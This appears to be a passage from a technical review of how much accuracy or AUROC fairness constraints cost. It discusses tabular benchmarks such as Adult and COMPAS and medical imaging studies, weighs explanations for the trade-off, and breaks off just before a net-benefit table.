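On the standard tabular datasets, the better recent methods reduce the gap in selection rates to under 3 percentage points and lose between zero and about 3 points of accuracy. Recent papers also report losses of 4 to 8 points, but most of those come from methods that weaken the model as well as constraining it. The loss differs between datasets. Researchers have proposed several reasons but have rarely tested them one at a time.

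### Two papers from 2017

In 2017 Berk, Heidari and colleagues defined a "price of fairness" in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* and computed it on six datasets. They trained linear and logistic regressions with a penalty for treating two groups differently, and measured how much of this unfairness the model had without the penalty. They then looked for the most accurate model that was allowed only a share α of it:

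price of fairness at α = (lowest error with at most α of the original unfairness) / (error with no constraint)

A price of 1 means the error did not rise, and 1.1 means it rose by 10%. The error is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes, so the price does not convert into percentage points of accuracy. The group penalty compares the two groups' average predictions among people with the same outcome. Higher predictions for one group's positives can offset higher predictions for the other group's negatives, so the penalty is less strict than equalized odds.

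The price of fairness rose only mildly on COMPAS and on a set of prison sentences, but steadily on Law School and on data about violent crime in US communities. On Law School, the price of group fairness was much higher with a single model for men and women than with separate models, which fits the theory that attribute-aware classifiers can meet a fairness constraint with less loss of accuracy. Berk and colleagues concluded that the trade-off depends on the domain. Their measure does not reflect the size of the original gap, so halving a gap of 2 points and halving a gap of 20 points both count as α = 0.5.

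In the same year, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues published *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which measured the cost in public safety. They used records of Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS data. They started with a rule that detains the 30% of defendants most likely to commit a violent crime if released. Meeting each fairness criterion requires releasing some of these defendants and detaining low-risk defendants in their place.

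| Criterion | Estimated increase in violent crime | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The number of detainees is fixed, so the loss comes from worse choices about whom to detain. The increases are relative to the violent crime committed by defendants released under the original rule, and they are a poor measure of lost accuracy. A few extra crimes among thousands of defendants could raise violent crime by several percent but lower accuracy by much less than a percentage point.

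### How often 17 methods lowered performance

Chen and colleagues counted how often fairness methods reduce performance on five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, MEPS and Bank. Three of these have two protected attributes and the other two have one, which makes eight tasks. They tested 12 distinct methods, or 17 counting variants aimed at different gaps, on seven types of model: logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and four neural networks. One method could not run on two of the datasets, which left 938 combinations of method, task and model. They ran each combination on 50 random splits of the data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

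Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases on average. The share ranged from 42% to 66% depending on the measure, and was highest for accuracy. In 42% of cases on average, the fall was also large relative to the variation between runs, by a conventional statistical standard.

The study shows that losses are common but not that they are big, because a large effect in this sense can be a small loss of accuracy. On Adult, each test set has about 13,600 people, so sampling alone makes accuracy vary between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. A fall of a quarter of a point would count as large. On German Credit, with 300 people in each test set, the fall would have to be about 2 points.

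Changes in accuracy and F1 were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.41 across all 938 combinations. The correlation was significantly positive in only 27 of the 56 pairs of task and model. Recall among true positives and recall among true negatives moved in opposite directions in all 56 pairs. This happens when a method mainly changes how many people the classifier selects, which can change F1 without changing the quality of the scores.

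The table shows the average rank of five methods on three measures, where 1 would mean the smallest loss among the 17.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairway (removes ambiguous training examples, then tunes for accuracy and fairness) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Reweighting | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Reject-option classification, aimed at equal opportunity | 11 | 7 | 2 |
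| Learned fair representations | 14 | 11 | 16 |

Reject-option classification changes the decisions closest to the threshold. It was among the worst methods for accuracy and among the best for balanced accuracy, probably because IBM's toolkit sets the method's threshold to maximize balanced accuracy.

The methods also often failed to reduce the gaps. They significantly narrowed the gap in selection rates in 59% of combinations, the gap in true positive rates in 52%, and the gap in overall error rates in only 24%. Learned fair representations narrowed gaps most often, in 71% of cases, but caused a large fall in performance in 89%. Reweighting caused a significant fall in 27% of cases and a large one in 10%.

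Fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of runs, but the risk would be much lower for a developer who chose a sound method for the right criterion. The 25% figure covers several measures of each, including gaps that a method was not designed to close. For example, a version of reject-option classification that targets selection rates lowered accuracy while widening the selection-rate gap in 1.3% of runs and the equalized-odds gap in 22.6%. The share of runs in which both fairness and performance got worse also varied by method, from 12% for reweighting to 68% for a method that adjusts calibrated scores.

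The trade-off was best on COMPAS, where the two labels are almost equally common, and worst on Bank, where 87.3% of customers have the same label. Chen and colleagues concluded that unbalanced data make the trade-off worse. Part of this difference comes from their use of the Fairea baseline. An ordinary model is about 90% accurate on Bank, so replacing half its predictions with the more common label halves the gap and lowers accuracy by about 1 point. On COMPAS, the same step lowers accuracy by about 6 points. A method that halved the gap and lost 2 points of accuracy would therefore beat the baseline on COMPAS but not on Bank.

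### Losses measured in 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers report accuracy and gaps between groups before and after a constraint. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained neural networks with five fairness penalties and averaged the results over ten splits of the data. Their own penalty compares the two groups' full score distributions and is zero only when they are identical. Some older penalties compare only the groups' averages.

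Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, worked with AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules and trains each new rule mostly on the cases that earlier ones got wrong. Their method, FairProj, shifts the training weights before each round so that positive examples from the two groups carry similar total weight. They averaged their results over ten splits. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, mainly studied cases where group membership is unrecorded, but for comparison they included a model constrained using true group membership.

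For Liu and colleagues' demographic-parity results, the table shows the most accurate of the five penalties that left a gap under 3 points. For Asiaee and Aryan, it shows the most accurate method that left a gap of 5 points or less. Choosing the best result after the fact makes the accuracy losses look slightly smaller than a developer should expect. Rows with different remaining gaps are not directly comparable.

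| Dataset and attribute | Criterion | Gap before and after (points) | Accuracy before and after | Loss (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | demographic parity | 16.5 to 2.4 | 85.6% to 83.3% | 2.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| Adult, race | demographic parity | 13.5 to 2.5 | 84.4% to 83.6% | 0.8 | Liu and colleagues |
| COMPAS, sex | demographic parity | 13.2 to 1.3 | 66.9% to 64.3% | 2.6 | Liu and colleagues |
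| COMPAS, race | demographic parity | 17.2 to 1.8 | 67.0% to 65.6% | 1.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| Folktables income, sex | demographic parity | 10.3 to 0.8 | 82.0% to 81.9% | 0.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Folktables income, race | demographic parity | 10.1 to 1.0 | 81.2% to 81.4% | −0.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| Adult, sex | demographic parity | 8.9 to 5.8 | 85.6% to 84.5% | 1.1 | Lin and Booth |
| Adult, sex | equal opportunity | 8.4 to 2.3 | 85.6% to 83.3% | 2.3 | Liu and colleagues |
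| Adult, sex | equal opportunity | 18.5 to 4.3 | 85.4% to 81.1% | 4.3 | Asiaee and Aryan |
| COMPAS, race | equal opportunity | 19.4 to 1.5 | 67.0% to 65.6% | 1.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| COMPAS, race | equal opportunity | 18.8 to 5.0 | 66.9% to 58.6% | 8.3 | Asiaee and Aryan |
| German Credit, sex | equal opportunity | 9.7 to 4.6 | 74.5% to 73.3% | 1.2 | Asiaee and Aryan |

The two results for equal opportunity on COMPAS start from almost the same accuracy and gap. One method lost 1.4 points of accuracy and left a gap of 1.5. The exponentiated-gradient reduction, which can do no better than the simple models it combines, lost 8.3 points and left a gap of 5.0. The papers used slightly different versions of the data, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 7 points, so most of the larger loss was probably avoidable.

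On Adult and German Credit, the same reduction left no gap, and its accuracy was 76.1% and 70.0% in every split. Those are the shares of the more common label in the two datasets, so it almost certainly gave everyone the same prediction. The table omits these results, which would appear as losses of 9.3 and 4.5 points, the largest that an exact constraint could cause for those models.

Besides the constraint, early stopping also likely contributed to FairProj's accuracy loss on Adult. Training stops when a new rule does no better than chance on the unshifted weights. On Adult it stopped after about 10 of the planned 100 rounds, so the constrained model combined far fewer rules than the unconstrained one. Asiaee and Aryan proved a limit on how much the shifted weights slow learning, but the proof requires each rule's advantage over chance to exceed a "fairness cost" that grows with the size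 of the shift. In their Adult experiment, the advantage averaged 0.13 and the fairness cost 0.33, so the limit did not apply.

With a looser setting on COMPAS, the weights already met the limit, so FairProj changed nothing. It lost no accuracy, but the gap stayed at 18.8 points. In a table of accuracy losses alone, this would have looked like a fair model with no loss of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues found that narrowing one gap between groups can widen another. On Adult, all five penalties nearly equalized the selection rates of men and women, but four of them widened the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 points to between 12.5 and 20.2. The fifth, their own, narrowed both gaps and reduced accuracy the least, by 2.3 points compared with 2.7 to 3.8 for the others.

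Small differences between rows may not be meaningful. The unconstrained network was 85.6% accurate on Adult in the experiments on sex and 84.4% in those on race. This 1.2-point gap is larger than the reported loss for race, which was 0.8 points. If the higher baseline applied to both, equalizing selection rates by race would have lowered accuracy by 2.0 points.

### Differences between states and tasks

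A national average can also hide differences between places. Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on Folktables data from one US state and tested them in others. Accuracy and the gap between groups changed unpredictably from state to state. A classifier adjusted to give equal selection rates in one state could have a substantial gap in another, so an accuracy loss measured in the first state might not bring the same fairness in the second.

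In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) built 120 tasks from the same survey by combining the five Folktables prediction tasks with three protected attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states chosen for their different levels of bias. Each task has about 3,500 to 12,000 people.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table, it predicts the labels of other rows without further training. Kenfack and colleagues trained theirs, FairTFM, on 300,000 synthetic tables, picking a random column in each as the protected attribute. As in Zhao and Gordon's method, an adjustable penalty discouraged internal features that revealed this attribute.

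| Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 (foundation model, no constraint) | 77.0% | 12.1 points | 9.8 points | 14.5 points |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting, no constraint) | 74.4% | 11.6 points | 9.7 points | 14.4 points |
| Logistic regression, no constraint | 72.8% | 10.7 points | 9.4 points | 13.4 points |
| FairTFM, penalty 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 points | 6.5 points | 9.8 points |
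| FairTFM, penalty 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 points | 5.1 points | 7.6 points |
| FairTFM, penalty 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 points | 2.5 points | 7.2 points |

The measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the baseline. With a penalty of 0.7, FairTFM was 4.1 points less accurate than TabPFN-2.5, 1.5 points less accurate than XGBoost, and as accurate as logistic regression. TabPFN-2.5 is a larger and stronger model, so it is the wrong baseline for measuring the constraint's effect. The best comparison is with nanoTabPFN, the small network on which FairTFM is based, which was trained for as long on the same kind of synthetic data. On ten of the tasks, the two models had very similar accuracy and FairTFM had smaller gaps between groups, but a penalty of 25 lowered its accuracy.

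With the strongest penalty, FairTFM's selection-rate gap averaged 5.9 points with a standard deviation of 14. The paper describes the spread as variation between three random seeds, but it is so large that it probably reflects differences between tasks. The same average and spread would arise if about 15% of the tasks had a gap of 39 points and the rest had none. FairTFM therefore seems to have removed the gap on most tasks and barely reduced it on a few.

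The results also depended on the protected attribute. On the Alabama income task, Kenfack and colleagues compared FairTFM with ordinary models constrained by the exponentiated-gradient reduction. When the protected attribute was sex, FairTFM matched or beat the ordinary models on equal opportunity and equalized odds. For age, the ordinary models gave better trade-offs on both criteria, and for race every method left larger gaps.

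Tests of FairTFM also covered 12 tasks from six other datasets, including Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Law School. With the strongest penalty, 25, its selection-rate gap was 1.1 points, compared with 9.7 for TabPFN-2.5, and its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 79.3%. On the eight tasks from the four named datasets, always predicting the more common label would leave no gap and be right about 75% of the time. The penalty therefore probably lost more accuracy than any group-fairness constraint could require. FairTFM's scores still ranked people reasonably well, with an AUROC of 73.7%, so a better threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

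On the same 12 tasks, XGBoost with the reduction lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, and its selection-rate gap fell from 10.0 points to 6.2. But the permitted gap had almost no effect on the result. The measured gap was 6.8 points with a limit of 1 point and 6.6 points with a limit of 90. A limit of 90 points constrains almost nothing, so something else in the procedure must have narrowed the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by enforcing demographic parity.

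### Which explanations fit the results

In theory, the accuracy loss grows roughly with the square of the amount by which a constraint narrows the gap in selection rates. Results for men and women in the Adult dataset fit this well. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's thresholds narrowed the gap by 12.7 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Liu and colleagues narrowed it by 14.1 points with a different model and method. Scaling up from the first result predicts a loss of 2.1 points for theirs, and they measured 2.3.

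The size of the gap explains differences between datasets or attributes much less well. In COMPAS, the gap by race was larger than the gap by sex, but closing it reduced accuracy less. The best evidence that base rates themselves matter is still Goethals and colleagues' experiment on Adult, in which more similar base rates led to a smaller loss of accuracy, although they measured that loss with the number of selections fixed.

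The loss of accuracy may depend on how predictable the outcomes are, because changing a decision lowers expected accuracy only slightly when the person's score is near 50%. Models predict rearrest in COMPAS with only about 67% accuracy, so many defendants should have scores in this range. That may be why closing 15.5 points of the gap by race in COMPAS lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while closing 14.1 points of the gap by sex in Adult lowered it by 2.3. The loss of 2.6 points for sex in COMPAS does not fit this pattern. None of the three papers behind the table reports how many people scored near the threshold, so their results can't test this explanation directly.

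Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) give a more precise version of this explanation in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They proved that loosening a limit on the selection-rate gap recovers more accuracy when more cases lie near the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. They then trained models to place cases there, which gave better trade-offs on real data than setting thresholds on an ordinary model. This result supports the explanation, though the new training may have improved the models in other ways.

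Fairness constraints may reduce accuracy more when the most useful input also reveals group membership. Lin and Booth simulated 1,000 people in two groups of about equal size. When the outcome depended mainly on an input that differed between the groups, the error rate ranged from about 10% to 30% as they strengthened the fairness penalty. When it depended mainly on an input with the same distribution in both groups, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%.

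The two simulation settings differ in more than the overlap between the useful input and group membership. The formulas imply base rates of about 17% and 41% in the first setting, a difference of 24 points, but 16% and 22% in the second, a difference of 6. The larger loss could come from the difference in base rates as much as from the overlap.

Asiaee and Aryan suggest a similar reason for FairProj's poor results on COMPAS: the inputs that predict rearrest may be hard to separate from race. But Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the same gap while losing 1.4 points of accuracy, so the data did not rule out a solution with a small accuracy loss.

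**Group size.** A small group should lower the total cost of demographic parity. If the scores near the threshold are equally dense in both groups, the cost is proportional to

(share in group 1) × (share in group 0) × (gap closed)²

Women make up about a third of the people in the Adult dataset, and non-white people about a seventh. Given the measured loss of 2.3 points for sex, the formula predicts a loss of 0.8 points for race, which matches the reported figure. They would not match if the loss were measured against the better of the two baselines, which gives a loss of 2.0 points.

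The same calculation fails on COMPAS. Women are about a fifth of defendants, while the racial groups are closer in size, and the gap by race was wider. The formula predicts that parity by race will reduce accuracy about two and a half times as much as parity by sex, but it reduced accuracy only about half as much as parity by sex did. The data cover only about 6,000 defendants, so some of the discrepancy could be chance. The cleanest test is again Goethals and colleagues' experiment, in which shrinking the disadvantaged group reduced the accuracy loss.

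**Class imbalance.** An uneven split of labels limits the accuracy loss. An exact constraint could lower accuracy by at most about 4.5 points for the German Credit model in the table, 9.5 for the Adult model in the experiments on sex, and 12.5 for the COMPAS models. Apart from the 8.3 points on COMPAS, every loss in the table is less than half its limit, so imbalance does not explain why most of the losses are small. The losses also do not rise or fall consistently with imbalance across the datasets. Chen and colleagues found worse trade-offs on unbalanced data, but their baseline is harder to beat there, and their datasets also differ in size, subject and base rates. None of these studies varied only the label balance within a dataset.

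Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness is harder to achieve on COMPAS because it has only 6,172 records. A small sample makes thresholds and penalties less reliable and the accuracy loss harder to measure. On German Credit, the reported loss of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 1 point over the ten splits, so the true loss could easily be zero or more than 2 points. No study described here has isolated the effect of sample size on the accuracy loss. A direct test would be to train the same constrained and unconstrained models on increasingly large samples of one dataset, and the Folktables data are large enough for this.

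## The measured cost on medical data

Medical studies usually report the loss in AUROC (also called AUC) rather than in accuracy. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. In recent imaging studies, the best methods narrowed gaps between groups while losing less than 1 point of AUROC, and others lost up to 6 points. But a small change in AUROC can accompany a large change in who gets a diagnosis, or in what the same score means for women and men.

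### Disease rates and clinical thresholds

The prevalence of a disease, meaning the share of a group that has it, can differ between groups for biological reasons. Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) studied chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public dataset, in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. Fluid around the lungs was present in 28.5% of cases among patients aged 40 or under, 38.4% among those aged 41 to 60, and 45.6% among older patients.

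A model that diagnosed everyone correctly would therefore have a gap of 17.1 points between the selection rates of the youngest and oldest groups, which demographic parity does not allow. Under parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 17.1 points, by Zhao and Gordon's bound. The smallest selection-rate gap among the classifiers that Franco and colleagues trained on these X-rays was 16.0 points, close to the true difference in prevalence. They used demographic parity only as a secondary measure because prevalence affects it so directly.

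Many diseases are rare among the people a clinic tests, so a model can be highly accurate without finding a single case. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, so a clinic may order a test at a predicted risk far below 50%. If one missed case is as bad as four unnecessary tests, testing a patient with a risk of η is worthwhile when 4η > 1 − η, or when the risk is above 20%. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it does not measure this clinic's losses.

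### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a new training method that halves every patient's score leaves it unchanged. But a clinic that still tests everyone who scores above 20% would now test only the people who would have scored above 40% before. If the original scores were correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of sick patients the clinic misses rises from 4% to 16%.

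The clinic could fix this by halving its threshold. The problem is harder to fix when a method changes the order of patients near the threshold. AUROC covers every threshold, so a better order among low-risk patients can offset a worse order near the threshold the clinic uses. Comparing AUROC within each group also misses some differences between groups. For example, raising every score in one group by the same amount moves more of its members above the threshold but leaves the group's AUROC unchanged.

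Franco and colleagues measured AUROC, balanced accuracy and F1 for the same models. They trained four kinds of classifier, two of which ran on a simulated quantum computer, on the X-rays and on photographs of skin lesions. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, training with an equalized-odds penalty, and training with both. The penalty discourages differences between groups' average scores among patients with the same diagnosis. The table shows four of the 24 results, averaged over five runs.

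| Images and classifier | Method | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, quantum support vector machine | adversarial training | 79.3% to 80.2% | 76.6% to 70.5% | 0.640 to 0.552 |
| Skin, neural network | penalty | 77.6% to 76.9% | 69.3% to 76.1% | 0.543 to 0.632 |
| Chest, support vector machine | both | 78.3% to 78.9% | 73.2% to 70.9% | 0.611 to 0.582 |
| Chest, quantum neural network | penalty | 79.0% to 78.6% | 69.1% to 72.9% | 0.561 to 0.608 |

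In each row, AUROC changed by less than a point, while F1 changed in the opposite direction by 0.03 to 0.09. Chance may explain part of these contrasts, because the standard deviation of F1 between runs was 0.04 to 0.07 and the rows show the clearest of many contrasts.

Franco and colleagues proposed accepting a fairness method only if it narrows the AUROC gap between groups and lowers overall AUROC by no more than 2 points. Fourteen of the 24 combinations passed. The rule excluded a quantum neural network whose gap between skin-type groups had shrunk from 15.9 points to 1.1, because its overall AUROC had fallen by 4.2 points. But it allowed the quantum support vector machine in the first row of the table, whose balanced accuracy had fallen by 6.1 points. The rule therefore also needs a limit on how much performance can fall at the threshold the clinic uses.

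### Clinical records

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, studied 25 combinations of patient database, clinical outcome and protected attribute. For each combination, they added a fairness penalty R to the training objective and varied its strength, λ:

average prediction loss + λR

The researchers tried six versions of the penalty. For demographic parity, the penalty compares the groups' scores across all patients. For equal opportunity, it compares scores only among patients who had the outcome, and for equalized odds, it also compares scores among patients who did not. After training, they measured the remaining violation as the Wasserstein distance between each group's scores and everyone's scores.

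The penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups in nearly every experiment. Overall performance can fall only because patients from different groups change places in the ranking, but a fall within a group means the model has become worse at predicting outcomes for that group's members. The effects on calibration and on the ranking of patients from different groups varied between experiments.

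These penalties push the model to give sick patients the same distribution of scores in every group, and to do the same for healthy patients. The groups then have equal error rates at every threshold, rather than at just one, and therefore identical ROC curves. Matching the curves may require lowering the better-predicted group's whole curve, whereas setting a separate threshold for each group leaves the scores unchanged. Part of the loss that Pfohl and colleagues measured may therefore come from the kind of penalty they used.

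Accuracy was the same with and without fairness constraints on two other clinical datasets, one from an HIV drug trial and one from a US survey of diabetes risk factors. Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRPLAI*, constrained standard classifiers with two Fairlearn tools, the exponentiated-gradient reduction and group thresholds. On Adult, COMPAS and a set of Portuguese school records, accuracy fell by at most 6 points.

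Sanchez and colleagues did not report how much the constraint narrowed the gaps in these tests. In a separate test on the diabetes data, the gap in selection rates was consistently small, so there may have been little for the constraint to narrow.

Accuracy fell much further when the researchers also required differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one patient. With both requirements, accuracy fell from 82% to 61% on the HIV data and from 72% to 66% on the diabetes data. As with the large MEPS losses described earlier, most of this drop probably came from something other than the fairness constraint, in this case privacy. In a test that varied only the amount of noise, accuracy ranged from 50% to 69% on the HIV data and from 62% to 71% on the diabetes data.

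### Equalized odds in medical images

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, developed a penalty that covers age, race and sex at once. Training proceeds in small batches of images. For each batch, the method works as follows:

1. Find the group whose sick patients have the lowest average score. Penalize the model if that group's lowest-scoring sick patients score below the highest-scoring healthy patients in the batch.
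2. Find the group whose healthy patients have the highest average score. Penalize the model if that group's highest-scoring healthy patients score above the lowest-scoring sick patients in the batch.
3. Add both penalties to the ordinary training loss.

A group might be women, Black patients or people over 60. The method uses smooth approximations of the highest and lowest scores, so several badly scored patients influence each step rather than just the most extreme one.

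The researchers tested the penalty on 3,300 eye scans, used to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR dataset, used to detect three conditions. They measured violations of equalized odds with ratios instead of differences:

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR)

The table gives the average disparity across age, race and sex, and the loss of AUROC in percentage points, over six runs.

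| Method | Disparity, eye scans | AUROC lost | Disparity, X-rays | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.154 | 1.0 |
| GDRO (more weight on the worst-served group) | 0.323 | 1.1 | 0.163 | 0.8 |
| FairBatch (adjusts the mix of each batch) | 0.330 | 2.8 | 0.195 | 0.9 |
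| JTT (more weight on misclassified images) | 0.273 | 6.1 | 0.156 | 1.5 |
| FaMI (removes information about the group) | 0.252 | 6.1 | 0.165 | 2.2 |

On the eye scans, two other methods lost 6.1 points of AUROC and still left larger disparities than the worst-group penalty, which lost 0.6 points. At least 5.5 points of their loss was avoidable. On the X-rays, the penalty lost 0.7 points, with a standard error of 0.5, so the true loss could be close to zero.

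The penalty did not achieve equalized odds. For a single attribute, a disparity of 0.23 could mean true positive rates of 85% and 90% and false positive rates of 15% and 25%. Kurian and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced disparities further but lowered AUROC more, so closing the remaining gaps would probably lower it by more than 0.6 points.

These results are weak evidence about decisions in a clinic. Kurian and colleagues set the threshold to maximize TPR − FPR, which also maximizes balanced accuracy, and they did not report accuracy or F1 at that threshold. A clinic that considers missed cases worse than false alarms would choose a different threshold. The X-rays also came only from patients with at least one of the three conditions, whereas many patients in an ordinary clinic have none.

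### Narrowing gaps without harming any group

A method can narrow the gap between groups by making predictions worse for everyone. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by comparing each group's AUROC before and after mitigation. The table shows their skin-lesion results by sex. FSCL+ trains the model to group images by diagnosis while hiding the patient's sex, and FairSDE is the researchers' own method.

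| Method | AUROC, worse-served sex | AUROC, better-served sex | AUROC, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
| FSCL+ | 81.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| FairSDE | 83.5% | 86.1% | 84.8% |

FSCL+ nearly eliminated the gap between the sexes, but it lowered AUROC by 3.0 points for the better-served sex and by 1.0 point for the other. This is worse than levelling down, because the method also harmed the group it was meant to help. For age groups, it lowered the worst-served group's AUROC from 75.1% to 70.7% and widened the gap from 13.1 to 15.8 points.

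FairSDE takes the opposite approach, training the model to represent each group's images separately and then adding a classifier for each group. A group with few images may get a poor classifier, so the researchers also keep an ordinary model trained on everyone. They use a group's own model only where it does at least as well as the ordinary one on validation data. They describe two ways of choosing between the models. One gives each group whichever model is better for it. The other minimizes the gap between groups, provided that no group does worse than under the ordinary model.

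FairSDE raised both overall AUROC and the worst-served group's AUROC in all six comparisons, which covered skin lesions, chest X-rays and glaucoma. The gains were small, at 0.1 to 0.7 points overall and at most 0.9 points for the worst-served group, and they came from only three runs. The gaps between groups also narrowed only slightly. For skin lesions, the gap between age groups fell from 13.1 to 12.2 points.

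Aiming for a small gap lowered performance even under the no-harm rule. On the glaucoma data, choosing the better model for each sex gave average AUROCs of 81.2% for one sex and 83.5% for the other. Choosing for the smallest gap left the first figure unchanged and lowered the second to 82.9%.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that a group will do better on new patients. In one glaucoma run, the model chosen for one sex had an AUROC of 83.7% on the test data, compared with 83.8% for the ordinary model. That difference is trivial, but a hospital whose patients differ from those in the validation data could see a larger one.

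FairSDE's results show that some gaps come from a model that fits one group poorly and that better modelling can narrow them. A simpler method worked even better on the glaucoma data, where the groups were of similar size. It gave each group its own classifier but not its own representation of the images, and it raised overall AUROC from 81.6% to 84.4% and cut the gap between the sexes from 2.4 points to 0.4. On the skin lesions, where group sizes were uneven, it did worse than ordinary training. FairSDE equalizes AUROC, so its results do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose under equalized odds at a fixed threshold.

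### Removing information about sex from chest X-ray models

A model can often predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even without being trained to. Some researchers try to remove this information so that the model cannot use it. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that removing it can make the model's risk estimates too high for one sex and too low for the other.

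The study used CheXpert images to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). It compared an ordinary model with two methods of transforming the model's internal features. Matching all patients gives women and men the same distribution of features, which implies demographic parity. Matching by diagnosis does this separately for patients with the disease and patients without it, which implies equalized odds.

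The last column of the table shows the calibration gap between women and men. For each sex, the researchers calculated the calibration intercept, which is the amount they would have to add to the log-odds of every score to make the scores correct on average. A gap of zero between the two intercepts means that scores are equally well calibrated on average for both sexes.

| Disease and method | AUROC | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in calibration intercepts |
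|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema, ordinary | 83.9% | 14.7 points | 10.2 points | 0.09 |
| Edema, matching all patients | 83.0% | 0.9 points | 4.8 points | 0.80 |
| Edema, matching by diagnosis | 83.4% | 5.4 points | 1.6 points | 0.58 |
| Cardiomegaly, ordinary | 84.8% | 13.0 points | 9.2 points | 0.19 |
| Cardiomegaly, matching all patients | 84.0% | 0.5 points | 5.1 points | 0.96 |
| Cardiomegaly, matching by diagnosis | 84.4% | 3.6 points | 1.4 points | 0.74 |

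After the researchers matched all patients, a score of 30% for edema corresponded to a risk of about 20% for a woman and 35% for a man, so a doctor who trusted the score would overtreat women and undertreat men. Reporting only AUROC and the gaps in decisions would hide this error and make both methods appear to do almost no harm.

Edema was present in 20.5% of women's test images and 30.9% of men's. Matching gave both sexes an average score of between 27% and 28%, which is 6.9 points too high for women and 3.2 points too low for men. If two groups have the same average score but different prevalence, that average must be wrong for at least one of them, and the two errors add up to the difference in prevalence.

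Parikh and colleagues created most of that difference by removing half of the women's positive images from the data. Calculations from the test set suggest that, without this removal, about 34% of women's images and 31% of men's would have shown edema, and about 16% of each would have shown cardiomegaly. Matching would probably have distorted the scores much less on the original images, so the experiment is better evidence about diseases whose prevalence differs between the sexes.

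Many methods meant to remove such information leave most of it in place. After adversarial training, a separate classifier could still identify a patient's sex from the model's features with an AUROC of about 95%. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods failed to remove the information completely. Weakening a model's reliance on sex may help it avoid misleading shortcuts, but removing all information about sex also removes signs of disease that are more common in one sex.

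### Are equal error rates the right aim in diagnosis?

Researchers disagree about whether a diagnostic model should have equal error rates or should give each patient the most accurate risk estimate. It generally cannot do both at every threshold if prevalence differs. Let p be the prevalence in a group, m₁ the average score of its sick patients and m₀ the average score of its healthy patients. If scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its prevalence:

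p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀

For imperfect predictions, this rearranges to

m₀ / (1 − m₁) = p / (1 − p)

If two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, they would have the same m₁ and m₀, so the left side would be the same for both. But the right side differs whenever the groups have different prevalences. This conflict disappears only if predictions are perfect, with m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0.

The conflict is weaker for decisions at a single threshold. Parikh and colleagues note that calibrated scores can still lead to decisions with equal error rates. A hospital could show doctors the calibrated scores and use group-specific rules for automatic referrals. But two patients with the same risk could then receive different decisions because they belong to different groups.

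**The case for clinical benefit.** Supporters of this view prefer to measure how much good the decisions do. A common measure is net benefit, which counts the cases a model finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm. If the clinic acts at a risk of t,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

When the threshold t is 20%, each false alarm offsets a quarter of the benefit of finding a true case. Treating a patient with risk η adds (η − t) / (1 − t) to the net benefit on average, so treating everyone whose risk is above t, in every group, gives the highest net benefit.

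Enforcing equal opportunity can therefore reduce net benefit in both groups. The table uses case 2 again, where scores are correct and spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group 1 and from 0 to 0.5 in group 0. The clinic acts at 20%, and the constrained rule uses the thresholds that lose the least net benefit overall.

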